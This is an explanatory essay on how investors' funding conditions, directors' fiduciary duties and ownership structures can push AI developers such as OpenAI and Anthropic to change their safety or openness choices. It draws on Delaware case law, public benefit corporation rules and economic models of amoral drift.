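# When obligations to investors override a developer's own safety or openness preferences

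## How can investors change what a technology developer releases or withholds?

In May 2025, OpenAI told California's attorney general that its recent investments were "conditioned on near-term structure changes". It said this in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter defending its plan to reorganise the company. OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Its founders expected to fund it through donations, but the cost of computing power soon exceeded what donors would give, so OpenAI turned to investors.

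Many founders who develop dual-use technology say at first that they prefer to be cautious or to publish their work openly, then take money from investors who expect a return. (Dual-use technology, such as encryption, uranium enrichment, genomics, spyware and advanced AI, has both civilian uses and military or seriously harmful ones.) When the company later releases something early or stops publishing, critics tend to blame the investment. They are sometimes right, but companies also change course for reasons that have little to do with their investors. Determining whether investors caused a change requires knowing who can make the company do what.

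### Owners, directors and managers

Stockholders own a company through equity, a share in whatever the company is worth once it has paid its debts. They normally elect a board of directors, which appoints and dismisses the chief executive and approves the largest decisions, such as a merger. The chief executive and other managers run the business day to day, and in most companies they decide when a product ships. Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with loyalty and care for the company and its stockholders or, in a nonprofit, for its charitable purpose.

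Ordinary shares combine a claim on profits with some control rights, which are powers to decide or veto something, such as electing directors or blocking a sale. In a typical start-up, investors gain control over time. Weiss writes in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that each investor who leads a large funding round usually takes a board seat, the founders' share of the vote shrinks as the company issues new stock, and investors may hold most of the seats in the later stages. They often have vetoes over strategic decisions well before that.

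A company can also separate the claim on profits from the votes that usually come with a share. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this when it prepared to sell shares to the public, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Its Class N stock has the same claim on profits as the shares on public sale but, with narrow legal exceptions, no votes. The holders are mainly strategic business partners. Class F stock has no claim on profits but carries 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, and a company that the founders organised holds it. Class T stock also has no claim on profits, but it elects a majority of the board. It belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company.

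A business partner could invest billions of dollars in Anthropic without getting a vote on who sits on its board. But if that partner also supplied computers that Anthropic could not easily replace, it would have influence regardless of which class of shares it held.

### Five channels of pressure

Investors' interests can affect a developer's release decisions through legal duties, contract terms, threats to withhold the next round of money or computing power, staff whose wealth depends partly on their shares, or a sale of the company.

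People usually mention legal duty first: directors must be loyal to stockholders, so a stockholder might sue them for shelving a profitable product. This worry led OpenAI and Anthropic to choose unusual legal forms. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' returns, the interests of those it affects and a stated public benefit. Weiss considers the worry largely overstated because directors of an ordinary company can usually defend a safety decision as good for the company's long-run value, courts rarely second-guess them, and investors who sue start-ups damage their own reputations. The duty might still have some effect, since a director who wrongly thinks the law requires a release may vote for one.

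A contract can state more clearly what an investor requires. It can include a funding condition, a term that makes money available, or lets the investor keep or recover it, only if the company does a stated thing. SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) describes a clear example. In March 2025, SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, agreed to arrange up to $40 billion for OpenAI in two payments. The first was $10 billion. The second would be up to $30 billion if, by the end of the year (or, in some circumstances, by early 2026), OpenAI's for-profit arm changed how it divided its profits, and $10 billion if it did not, so up to $20 billion depended on the change. OpenAI completed its restructuring in October, and SoftBank paid its remaining $22.5 billion on December 26, according to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI*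 (2025). The published condition concerned who gets the profits and did not mention testing a model for longer or releasing it sooner. Anyone who thinks it affected safety has to explain how a change in profit distribution led to that effect.

Investors can also apply pressure without putting anything in writing. Venture investors provide money in stages, so a start-up that has nearly spent its latest instalment has to consider their views. It can look for money elsewhere, but new investors tend to be put off if an existing one, who presumably knows the company well, refuses to invest more. Large technology firms have additional influence because they supply computing power as well as money. Weiss notes that these firms often care less about the return on their shares than about early access to the technology or sales of their cloud services. Microsoft has provided OpenAI with both money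 and supercomputers, and critics say this gives Microsoft something close to control. OpenAI denies that Microsoft has ever controlled it.

Weiss illustrates this kind of threat with a hypothetical start-up whose controller cares only about the good of society. Its product would be worth V to society if released today. A safety feature would add 10 to that value but would take time and reduce profits. The company is nearly out of cash, and its only investor, who is indifferent to V, threatens to cut off funding unless the product is released immediately. If the company closes, society gets 0. Without the threat, the controller can choose the better of V + 10 and 0, but the threat reduces the first option to V.

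| Value without the feature (V) | Value with the feature | Choice without pressure | Choice under the threat | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | No release (0) | Let the company close (0) | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Release with the feature (5) | Let the company close (0) | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Release with the feature (15) | Release without the feature (5) | 10 |

In general, the loss from the threat is max(V + 10, 0) − max(V, 0). It is zero when V is below −10, rises to 10 as V increases to zero, and stays at that maximum for every product that would do some good even without the feature. The controller gives way in those cases for honest reasons, because a less safe product is better than none. A controller who refused every such bargain would resist the pressure but would also give up products that do more good than harm.

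The example assumes that the investor is willing to lose the whole stake and that the company has no other source of funding. Both assumptions suit a small start-up better than a famous laboratory with many willing investors. It isn't obvious which of these OpenAI resembled. OpenAI told the attorney general in a letter that many potential investors had declined because of its structure. A commenter on *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, an article about the letter, replied that the funding round could still have been oversubscribed, but agreed that OpenAI got the money only by promising to change.

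Employees can also put pressure on a developer. Start-ups commonly pay below-market salaries and make up the difference in shares, which gives staff their own reason to want the company's value to rise. They can threaten to quit, as nearly all of OpenAI's employees did when its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Altman was back within five days. Whether money motivated the employees is disputed. OpenAI told the attorney general that there was "zero support" for the idea. Former staff, however, point to financial incentives and distrust inside the company, according to a summary of *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*. A stake in the company does not always make people keen to release its products. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that staff at both companies were alarmed about their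 employers' unreleased models.

A sale works differently, since it replaces the people who decide. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). In Gadinis's view, even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate, refusing his offer would have breached their fiduciary duty, because it was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. The duty pushes directors to sell, and the new owner then makes the rules. OpenAI's plan in 2025 gave its nonprofit parent a veto over any sale of the business, which would prevent such a takeover as long as the nonprofit was willing to use it.

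### Safety preferences and openness preferences

A developer with a safety preference wants to delay a release, restrict who gets access, or test for longer. One with an openness preference wants to publish its methods, its code or, in AI, its weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. A model has open weights if its developer publishes them so that others can run and modify it.

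A developer's preferences for safety and openness can conflict. Once model weights are public, nobody can recall them or stop others from removing the safeguards. Keeping the weights private avoids this but gives up the outside scrutiny that publication allows.

Investors' usual interests can conflict with a developer's caution or with its openness. An investor in a hurry for revenue will want a cautious developer to sell access sooner, but will want an open developer to publish less, since competitors can copy whatever it gives away. So when a company stops publishing, the change may please both its investors and its safety staff, and the change alone doesn't show which group caused it.

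Investors do not always want speed. In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep pace (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company's shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The rise is weak evidence of how patient stockholders would be through a long pause, but it counts against the assumption that delay must cost them money.

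Because stockholders welcomed the pause, it is also rather weak evidence about Anthropic's protections against investors. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press before the share sale that the real test would come when the public benefit became costly. Such protections are tested only by a decision in which safety or openness costs money and someone with power wants the opposite.

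### Deciding whether investors were the cause

Showing that investors changed a decision requires a recorded preference, an identifiable obligation to investors, and a later decision that went against the preference. The preference has to be definite enough for a decision to contradict it. Google put its motto, "Don't Be Evil", in its 2004 prospectus, and people have argued ever since about whether the company abandoned it. A written promise to publish all research, or to finish a particular test before release, would leave much less to argue about. The obligation can arise through any of the five channels, but it must be traceable to a specific duty, contract, threat, shareholding or sale that came before the decision.

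Even a case with all three may have another explanation. The most common is competition, which is also the hardest to separate from investor pressure because it is often why a company needs the money. In its letter, OpenAI justified the restructuring partly by citing its rivals' spending, including $75 billion at Google. Kreps wonders whether American developers will loosen their guardrails as they compete with Chinese models that answer almost anything. One check is whether a developer in the same market with no outside investors made the same change at about the same time. If so, investors probably weren't the main reason.

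Governments also press developers, sometimes to restrict access to a model and sometimes to loosen limits on its use. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its GPT-5.6 model, with officials approving access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Had Anthropic given in, an observer who looked only at its list of investors would have wrongly attributed the decision to them.

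A celebrated founder can have as much informal power as any investor, because the company may be worth little without that person. A founder who badly wants to win a race may also blame investors for choices the founder wanted to make anyway. Or a founder who favoured publishing everything when the models were weak might sincerely come to think it reckless once they were strong. Private messages written before the investment are good evidence that such a change is sincere, and so is a willingness to stick to the new view when it costs the company money.

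A case is documented if all three elements are on record and the contract, or testimony from people involved in the decision, ties the change to the obligation. Other causes may have contributed, as long as they can't explain the change by themselves. A case is plausible if all three elements are present but another explanation fits about as well. It is not shown if an element is missing, if the decision came before the obligation, or if another explanation clearly fits better. A case that is not shown may still be true, because funding contracts are mostly private and an investor whose wishes are already known may never have to make a threat that could be recorded.

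## Does company law require directors to put returns before safety?

Delaware law rarely requires directors to release a product they consider unsafe. But once they decide to sell the company for cash, they must seek the best price, even from a buyer who cares less about safety. Delaware matters because most American start-ups incorporate there, and the law of the state where a company incorporates sets its directors' duties wherever it does business. Those duties also depend on whether the founders chose an ordinary corporation, a public benefit corporation (PBC) or a nonprofit.

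### Ordinary corporations

Directors of an ordinary corporation must try to increase its long-run value for stockholders. They can spend money on customers, employees or the public, but only if they believe the stockholders will eventually gain.

The best-known case on this duty is Dodge v. Ford, which the Michigan Supreme Court decided in 1919. Ford Motor Company had tens of millions of dollars in cash, but Henry Ford, its majority owner, stopped paying special dividends. He said he wanted to employ more people and make cars cheaper. John and Horace Dodge, who owned a tenth of the company and had started a rival one, sued. The court held that a business corporation exists mainly for its stockholders' profit and ordered the company to pay out about $19 million. But it left Ford in control of products and prices, and it refused to block his plan to expand production because judges are not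 business experts.

A Delaware court reached a similarly mixed result in 2010, in a dispute over craigslist, a classified-ads website. eBay had bought 28.4% of craigslist in 2004, according to *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, a case summary by the law firm Potter Anderson. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster owned the rest and ran the site largely as a free public service. After eBay launched a competing site, Newmark and Buckmaster adopted a "poison pill", a plan that dilutes the holding of anyone who buys shares past a set limit. They said it protected craigslist's culture. According to *The eBay Decision* (Voss, 2010), this was the first Delaware case on whether a company's culture could justify such a plan even if the plan did not benefit stockholder value.

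Chancellor William Chandler held that it could not. Newmark and Buckmaster had chosen a for-profit company, so they had to promote its value for stockholders. "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that," he wrote, in a passage that opens *The Corporate Objective after eBay v. Newmark* (2017). He cancelled the poison pill and an issue of new shares. He let craigslist keep its staggered board, in which only some seats come up for election each year, even though this arrangement stopped eBay from electing a director on its own. He did not order craigslist to charge for its free ads.

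Craigslist could keep its ads free but not its poison pill because courts examine the two kinds of decision differently. In a later case, *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, the judge distinguished what directors ought to do from the test a court uses to check whether they did it (Laster, 2024). For most decisions, courts apply the business judgment rule, which means they will not second-guess an informed, good-faith decision by directors who have no conflict of interest. When directors fend off a takeover or sell control, courts apply a stricter test and ask whether the directors acted reasonably and for proper reasons. Directors with a conflict of interest may have to prove that a transaction was entirely fair.

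Suppose a board delays an AI model for six months to finish testing, and a stockholder sues over the lost revenue. The business judgment rule would protect the directors unless the stockholder could show that they had a conflict of interest, failed to inform themselves, acted in bad faith or made a completely irrational choice. Weiss points out that an unsafe product can bring bad publicity, lawsuits and attention from regulators, any of which could badly damage a young company. Directors who delay a release because they honestly fear these harms are fulfilling their legal duties. Laster notes that officers, by contrast, may have to carry out board decisions they disagree with, so a chief executive who wants to wait may have to release the model if the board insists.

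The directors' position is weaker if they admit that the delay will cost stockholders money even in the long run and that they are doing it for the public anyway. Weiss reports that some scholars think the duty to stockholders is practically unenforceable except against directors who say this openly, as Newmark and Buckmaster more or less did. Keeping quiet also carries a risk, because directors who mislead investors about how they weigh safety against profit could be committing securities fraud. A start-up can ask its investors to promise not to sue over safety decisions, but Delaware courts enforce such promises only if they are narrow and reasonable, and never allow them to excuse a deliberate breach of loyalty.

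### Selling the company

Directors can't justify their decisions in a cash sale by long-run benefits to stockholders, because stockholders who take the cash will no longer own the company. The Delaware Supreme Court reached this conclusion in a 1986 case about the cosmetics company Revlon. As Laster recounts, Pantry Pride made a hostile offer of $47.50 a share, raised it in stages to $56.25, and announced that it would top any rival bid from the investment firm Forstmann Little. Revlon's board nevertheless agreed to sell to Forstmann at $57.25, on terms designed to end the bidding. It did so partly because Forstmann promised to support the value of notes that Revlon had recently issued to some of its investors.

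Forstmann's bid was a dollar higher than Pantry Pride's last one, but the court held that the directors had breached their duty of loyalty. Once the company was up for sale, they had become "auctioneers charged with getting the best price for the stockholders". They could not end the auction early to help the noteholders, even though many noteholders were probably stockholders too. By the same reasoning, the board of an ordinary AI company would breach its duty if it accepted the lower of two cash bids because that bidder promised to release models more slowly.

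When Twitter was sold, its directors' duty concerned the price, which left them little room to act on any view they had of Elon Musk's plans for moderating the site. In April 2022 Musk offered $54.20 a share in cash, or about $44 billion. The board adopted a poison pill, then agreed to the deal ten days later. Technology shares fell, and in July Musk tried to back out. Twitter's directors sued to make him complete the purchase, at a price by then far above the market's. The sale closed in October, and he removed the board and dismissed about half of the staff within two weeks.

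Delaware law does not make a board sell whenever someone offers more than the market price, so Berkeley law professor Gadinis probably goes a little too far in saying that Twitter's directors had to accept Musk's offer. In 2011 the Court of Chancery let the directors of Airgas, a gas supplier, reject an above-market bid from Air Products because they believed the company was worth more. But Twitter's own advisers thought Musk's price was fair, so its directors would have struggled to make the same argument.

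### Harm to people outside the company

The duty to stockholders leaves the public unprotected when a product is profitable for the company but harmful to everyone else. James McRitchie, a Meta stockholder, tried to address this by arguing that Meta's directors owed their duties to stockholders as diversified investors, and so had to weigh the harm Meta did to the rest of the economy. Large investors usually hold shares in hundreds of companies, and such institutions held 75% of Meta's publicly traded stock. If Meta makes money in ways that damage the wider economy, they may lose more on their other shares than they gain on Meta. Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, controls Meta and has most of his wealth in it. McRitchie pointed out that Meta had cited $5 billion of spending on safety but had spent $44 billion buying back its own shares in 2021.

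Laster dismissed the case in April 2024. He held that directors owe their duties to stockholders only in their role as owners of that particular company. One of his arguments was that diversified investors often own shares in both the buyer and the target in a takeover, so a higher price mostly moves money from one of their holdings to another. If directors served such investors, courts would ask whether a merger created value overall and care little about the price. In practice, courts ask whether the target's stockholders got a good deal.

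He agreed that companies can profit by pushing costs onto others, but thought governments should deal with this through regulation. Company law supports regulation by barring directors from treating fines as just another expense. Directors who knowingly break the law for profit are disloyal, even if their stockholders benefit. This rule does not protect the public from a dangerous product that breaks no law.

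Founders who want more can write it into the company's charter, its basic governing document. Laster offered sample wording that would limit a company to businesses that do not profit at the economy's expense, and said that stockholders could ask a court to cancel actions outside such a limit. An AI company's charter could presumably prohibit releasing a model before it passes a stated test. This would bind directors more firmly than a general promise to be careful, though investors might object for that reason.

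### Neglecting safety as a breach of duty

Stockholders have sometimes sued directors for giving too little attention to safety. These suits rest on Caremark, a 1996 decision about a health-care company that paid about $250 million to settle claims over illegal payments to doctors. The Court of Chancery said that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings legal problems to their attention. A board can fail by having no such system or by ignoring the warnings from one it has. Stockholders usually bring these claims as derivative suits, which means they sue on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company.

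Caremark claims almost always failed until 2019, when the Delaware Supreme Court decided Marchand v. Barnhill. Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The company recalled everything it made and laid off more than a third of its workforce. According to the complaint, its board had no committee on food safety, no regular discussion of it and no rule requiring managers to report problems to it. Blue Bell replied that its managers followed food regulations and received inspection reports. The court let the suit proceed because none of this showed that the directors themselves had tried to oversee the most important risk in their business.

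Two years later the Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft had killed 346 people. The stockholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, received no regular reports on it and treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. The judge refused to dismiss the case, and the directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. In both the Boeing and Blue Bell decisions, the judges held only that the allegations would amount to a breach if true, not that the directors were liable.

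These cases give directors good reason to ask about safety and record the answers, but much less reason to be cautious once they have heard them. A board that receives a worrying test report, discusses it seriously and lawfully releases the product anyway has probably met its duty of oversight. Both companies also worked under detailed safety regulations, so the courts could see clearly what their boards should have monitored. The duty also covers only harm to the company. McRitchie accused Meta's directors of failing to monitor damage to investors' other holdings, and Laster rejected that claim along with his others.

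### Public benefit corporations

Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) do not have to justify every safety measure as good for stockholders. Sections 362 and 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* require them to balance returns against the interests of people affected and the public benefit named in the charter, but do not rank or weight these interests. (A charter can do so, and OpenAI's has a special clause for safety and security decisions.) PBC directors can therefore delay a release for the public's sake and say so openly, whereas directors of an ordinary corporation are most open to legal challenge when they do this. Section 365 has no exception for a sale of the company, so PBC directors can probably also choose a more careful buyer over a higher bidder.

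The same freedom protects directors who choose profit. Under Section 365, they owe no duty to the people the public benefit is supposed to help. A balancing decision meets their duty to the company and its stockholders if it is informed, free of conflicts and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock does not by itself count as a conflict. Unless the charter provides otherwise, directors without a conflict who get the balance wrong have not acted in bad faith or breached their duty of loyalty. A standard charter clause can therefore spare them from paying damages.

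Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance, and section 367 sets a minimum holding. In a private company, they need at least 2% of the outstanding shares, though several stockholders can combine their holdings. If the company is worth $965 billion and all its shares have the same value, 2% is worth $19.3 billion. In a company listed on a national stock exchange, they need 2% of the shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. Listing the $965 billion company would therefore lower the threshold from $19.3 billion to $2 million.

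A wealthy critic of a listed AI company could easily afford the shares needed to sue. But to bring a derivative suit, the critic would normally need to have owned shares when the board made the decision, and would still have to overcome the directors' protection under section 365. The same thresholds apply to stockholders who think the directors cared too much about safety. Weiss found no report of anyone suing in Delaware to enforce a PBC's mission. Critics of OpenAI's restructuring called the obligation "toothless", and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes similar doubts among legal scholars. They are right that the PBC form does little to restrain a board that wants to put profit first, but it is more useful to a board that already wants to be careful and worries about its investors.

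Shareholders can also vote to end a company's PBC status. When Delaware introduced the form in 2013, a company needed the approval of 90% of each class of stock to become a PBC or stop being one, according to Potter Anderson's *Delaware Makes it Easier for Corporations to Become Public Benefit Corporations* (2020). The state relaxed this rule in 2015, and by 2020 the threshold was two-thirds. Since then, a simple majority of the voting stock has been enough unless the charter requires more. Lawmakers wanted to encourage companies to become PBCs, but the change also made it easier for investors with enough votes to end the directors' obligation to the public.

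Musk's AI company, xAI, incorporated in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a public benefit corporation (PBC), as Peterson reported in *Musk’s xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With ‘Positive Impact’ Goal*. It ended this status within about a year, in May 2024, without announcing the change, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time. A year later, Fortune (2025) still listed xAI among the AI companies that had chosen to be PBCs.

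Nevada's rules are stricter than Delaware's in some respects. Under the *Benefit Corporations* chapter of the Nevada Revised Statutes, a company can give up benefit corporation status only with two-thirds of the votes in every class of stock, including classes that normally can't vote. It must also publish a yearly report on the good it has done, whereas a Delaware PBC has to report only to its stockholders, every two years. A single director or a stockholder with 2% of a class can sue to enforce a Nevada company's mission. xAI still gave up the status before long. Any investors who held a separate class of stock must have agreed to the change, and xAI raised $6 billion from outside investors the same month. But the timing doesn't show that they asked for it, and Musk controlled the company and may have wanted fewer obligations himself.

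### Nonprofits

A nonprofit has no stockholders, so its directors owe their loyalty and care to its charitable purpose. It can charge for products, save money and own a profitable business, but it must use the proceeds for that purpose and can't distribute them to insiders. If it raises money through a for-profit subsidiary, the subsidiary's contracts can require investors to accept that the charitable purpose comes before their returns. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes an early agreement for OpenAI's for-profit arm that put the charitable purpose ahead of profits for the other participants.

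This is the only one of the three forms in which directors may not treat investors' returns as a goal in themselves, but it does not require them to be cautious. A board whose purpose is to make sure AI benefits humanity may conclude that it should hold a model back, or that it should release it as soon as possible. Courts generally give charity directors similar latitude to company directors, so an outsider would need to show more than poor judgment. The directors may also decide that the mission needs money and accept investors' conditions to get it.

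Usually only the directors and the state attorney general can sue over a breach of duty to a charity. Fortune reported that former OpenAI employees and other charities petitioned the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the company's restructuring. Musk, an early donor, went to court himself in Musk v. Altman. An attorney general has more power than a small stockholder and no financial stake, but must also supervise every other charity in the state and may not know much about AI. Section 363 of the Delaware Code prevents a nonprofit of OpenAI's type from simply merging into a PBC. The nonprofit can still set up a PBC and transfer its business to it if the attorney general does not object.

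| Form | Requires directors to | Permits them to | Forbids them to | Who can usually sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corporation | Pursue long-run value for stockholders, try to oversee central legal and safety risks, and seek the best price in a cash sale of control | Delay or cancel a release they think would hurt the company, or refuse to sell it | Knowingly sacrifice stockholders' long-run value for the public, or break the law for profit | Stockholders |
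| Public benefit corporation | Balance stockholders' returns, the interests of people affected and the stated public benefit | Give up some profit for safety, or some safety for profit | Ignore any of the three interests, or break the law for profit | For the balance, stockholders with 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed, $2 million of stock if that is less |
| Nonprofit | Serve the charitable purpose | Earn money, own a business, and release products quickly or slowly as the purpose demands | Put investors' returns ahead of the purpose, or share out profits among insiders | Directors and the state attorney general |

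## Does outside ownership weaken safety in general?

Directors can usually put safety first without breaking the law, but the owners who elect them may not want them to. Even when most owners would rather keep a costly safety measure, the company can still drop it, as Hart and Zingales (2017) showed in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*. They call this amoral drift, and it happens because the company's future is decided only on the basis of its market value.

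### How amoral drift works

Suppose a careful company has a million shares and is worth $100 million, so each share trades at $100. If its managers ran it carelessly, it would be worth $110 million but would do $30 million of harm to other people. Carelessness would make the owners $10 million richer and society as a whole $20 million poorer. A bidder who cares only about money offers $105 a share to anyone who will sell. The bidder also announces that if it gets more than half of the shares, it will force out the remaining holders at $102.

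A small stockholder who dislikes the harm would receive the following for each share:

| Choice | If the bid fails | If the bid succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | $105 | $105 |
| Keep | $100 | $102 |

The bidder pays $105 even if too few people sell, so selling is better whether or not the bid succeeds. A stockholder's concern about the harm could outweigh the money only if their sale made the harm more likely, and one small holder almost never decides whether a bid succeeds. A stockholder with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being decisive would count the $30 of harm per share as 3 cents, even if they minded harm to strangers as much as a personal loss. So everyone sells, the bidder makes $5 million, and the company becomes careless.

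If the stockholders vote on the policy instead, the result can change. A vote matters only when it is decisive, so Hart and Zingales assume that people vote as if theirs will be. Let λ be the weight a stockholder gives to a dollar of harm to others, from 0 for someone who ignores it to 1 for someone who minds it as much as a personal loss. The stockholder then compares $100 a share under the careful policy with 110 − 30λ under the alternative, and prefers the careful policy if λ is greater than one third. If stockholders who prefer it have most of the votes, the company stays careful, even though the same people would have sold to the bidder.

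No bidder has a matching reason to make a careless company careful, because the bidder would have to pay at least $110 million for a company that would then be worth $100 million. This part of the argument depends on the assumption that people feel responsible only for their own decisions and get no lasting pleasure from having prevented harm. Other economists have assumed that people do enjoy doing good, and in some of their models ethical buyers take over harmful companies.

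Hart and Zingales acknowledge that American law now prevents most takeovers of this kind. Delaware courts make it hard to force out the remaining holders at a much lower price, and poison pills in effect oblige a hostile bidder to win a vote first. They think the drift may persist because many boards and fund managers wrongly believe that they must maximise market value. Martin Shkreli, for example, raised the price of the drug Daraprim fifty-fold and said that Delaware law required him to maximise his stockholders' returns. He could easily have defended a lower price as good for the company's reputation. (In a cash sale the belief is correct, since the directors must then seek the best price.)

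Whether most stockholders would vote for caution is an empirical question. In *The New Corporate Governance*, Hart and Zingales (2022) describe a sharp rise in stockholder engagement on environmental and social issues, including some demands that may reduce a company's value. Competition makes the vote harder to predict. If a careless rival would take the careful company's customers and do the same harm, voting for caution may protect nobody. Hart and Zingales leave open what a conscientious stockholder should do in that case.

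### When investors take control

A start-up usually has a few large investors who know it well, so its owners do not face the small stockholder's problem. Its founder and investors can agree in advance who will decide what. In *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting*, Aghion and Bolton (1992) asked how a founder and an investor should divide control when no contract can foresee every decision. In their model, the investor wants only money, while the founder also gets personal benefits from the project, such as satisfaction or a better reputation.

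*Financial Contracting* (Hart, 2001) gives an example in which a founder has a 10% stake in a struggling project and would get $100 worth of personal benefit from continuing it. If continuing would lose $200, the founder and investor would together be better off stopping, but the founder would continue because stopping would save the founder only $20. The investor would stop the project in that case, but would also stop it if continuing would lose only $80, when it would be worth continuing. The contract should therefore give the investor control when the money at stake outweighs the founder's personal benefits, and otherwise leave control with the founder.

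It makes sense for investors to take over after poor results, which often call for closing a project or replacing its founder. Hart notes that success can also call for a new chief executive, but founders would have less reason to work hard if they lost their jobs after succeeding. In a short comment on the article, Vauhkonen (2002) showed that the model's main result holds only under an additional condition.

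In this model, a founder's wish to be careful would count as a personal benefit, and harm to outsiders would not count. Suppose a safety test costs $200, gives the founder $100 worth of peace of mind and saves the public $1,000. The investor would still control the decision and would cancel the test. A contract that suits both the founder and the investor can therefore be bad for everyone else. It can also take control from a cautious founder just when the company is short of money and can least afford a delay.

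Actual contracts resemble the model fairly closely. In *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World*, Kaplan and Stromberg (2003) examined 213 investments that venture capital firms made in 119 American companies, mostly in the late 1990s. Investors held a majority of board seats after 25% of the deals, founders after 14%, and neither side after 61%. Under the contract terms, investors would have a board majority in 36% of the deals if the company did badly. They would have a majority of stockholder votes in 53% of the deals if the founders met all their targets, and in 69% if the founders missed them. In one deal, the investors gained voting control if earnings fell below an agreed level.

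Investors also gave up power when companies did well. In 95% of the deals, their special shares turned into ordinary ones if the company went public on good enough terms, typically at three times the price the investors had paid. In about 15% of the deals, investors held back part of the money until the company met some condition. Some contracts gave founders a larger stake if the US drug regulator approved their product, so a contract can reward a founder for passing a safety test run by an outside body. Kaplan and Stromberg drew their sample from 14 venture firms they had a relationship with, and they did not study whether control affected product safety.

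Founders have since gained more power over their boards. *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle* (Ewens and Malenko, 2025) covers 7,780 American start-ups between 2002 and 2017. Founders and other executives most often controlled the board at the first financing, and investors controlled 62% of boards by the fourth. But the share of boards that investors controlled after the second round fell from 60% for companies first financed in 2003 to about 25% for those first financed in 2013. One reason was that start-ups needed less money. After Amazon began renting out computing power in 2006, investor control became less common in the industries where this saved companies the most on hardware.

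AI developers' computing costs should have the opposite effect, at least for developers without many willing investors. Ewens and Malenko also found that boards often go through a stage between founder control and investor control in which independent directors hold the deciding vote. These directors help settle disputes between founders and investors, but nobody appoints them to represent the public.

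### Employees and suppliers as owners

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, published in the Harvard Law Review in 2025, applies the idea of amoral drift to OpenAI and Anthropic. It argues that the pressure on them came from "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers who own a share of future profits and are very hard to replace. Both companies were still private then and had no mass of small stockholders for a bidder to buy out. They had protected their boards from ordinary stockholders, but not from superstakeholders. Altman once told an interviewer that losing Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyse OpenAI's work.

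The employees' stakes could be very valuable. A sale of their shares in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. The article predicts that both companies will probably drift towards profit, and says that becoming a public benefit corporation would not have prevented this at OpenAI.

This mechanism differs from the one Hart and Zingales described, although it has the same name. Their stockholders accept the careless policy because each has too little influence to feel responsible for it. OpenAI's employees and Microsoft had a lot of influence, so a vote on safety policy would not necessarily have changed what they wanted. The article openly presents its account of OpenAI as speculation. It also treats a financial stake as a reason to want riskier choices, which fits poorly with the alarm that staff at both companies have since voiced about unreleased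 models.

One of the article's proposals is to pay employees in shares whose number depends on meeting safety goals. But shares that vest after three years would give little protection against a danger that appears decades later. Another proposal is to issue bonds that the company need not repay if it keeps to its mission, but lenders probably wouldn't buy enough of them to fund an AI company.

### Injuries and deaths under different owners

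Famous cases are a poor guide to what usually happens, because people tend to study companies after something has gone wrong. Researchers have therefore compared injury and death rates across many workplaces and nursing homes.

Stock analysts publish forecasts of listed companies' earnings, and a company's share price can fall sharply if its earnings miss those forecasts by even a cent. Managers who expect to fall slightly short may cut spending or push staff to work faster. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, tested whether injuries are more common when managers face this pressure. They combined injury reports submitted to the US workplace safety regulator from 2002 to 2011 with financial data on 868 companies, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. This gave them more than 35,000 yearly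 records from individual workplaces.

*Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), the researchers' summary of their own study, compares companies that met earnings forecasts or beat them by no more than two cents a share with companies that missed them or beat them by more. Injury rates were about 12% higher in the first group. In the median workplace, about one worker in 24 was hurt in a year in that group, compared with one in 27 at the other companies. Within the first group, injuries were higher where managers had cut discretionary spending or got more output from each worker.

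The study's main weakness is that it infers pressure from results. Some companies land just above their forecasts by luck, while others cut corners, still miss by a cent, and fall into the comparison group. These errors probably make the effect look smaller than it is. A more serious possibility is that badly managed companies both struggle to meet forecasts and injure more people, and that the statistical controls don't fully account for this.

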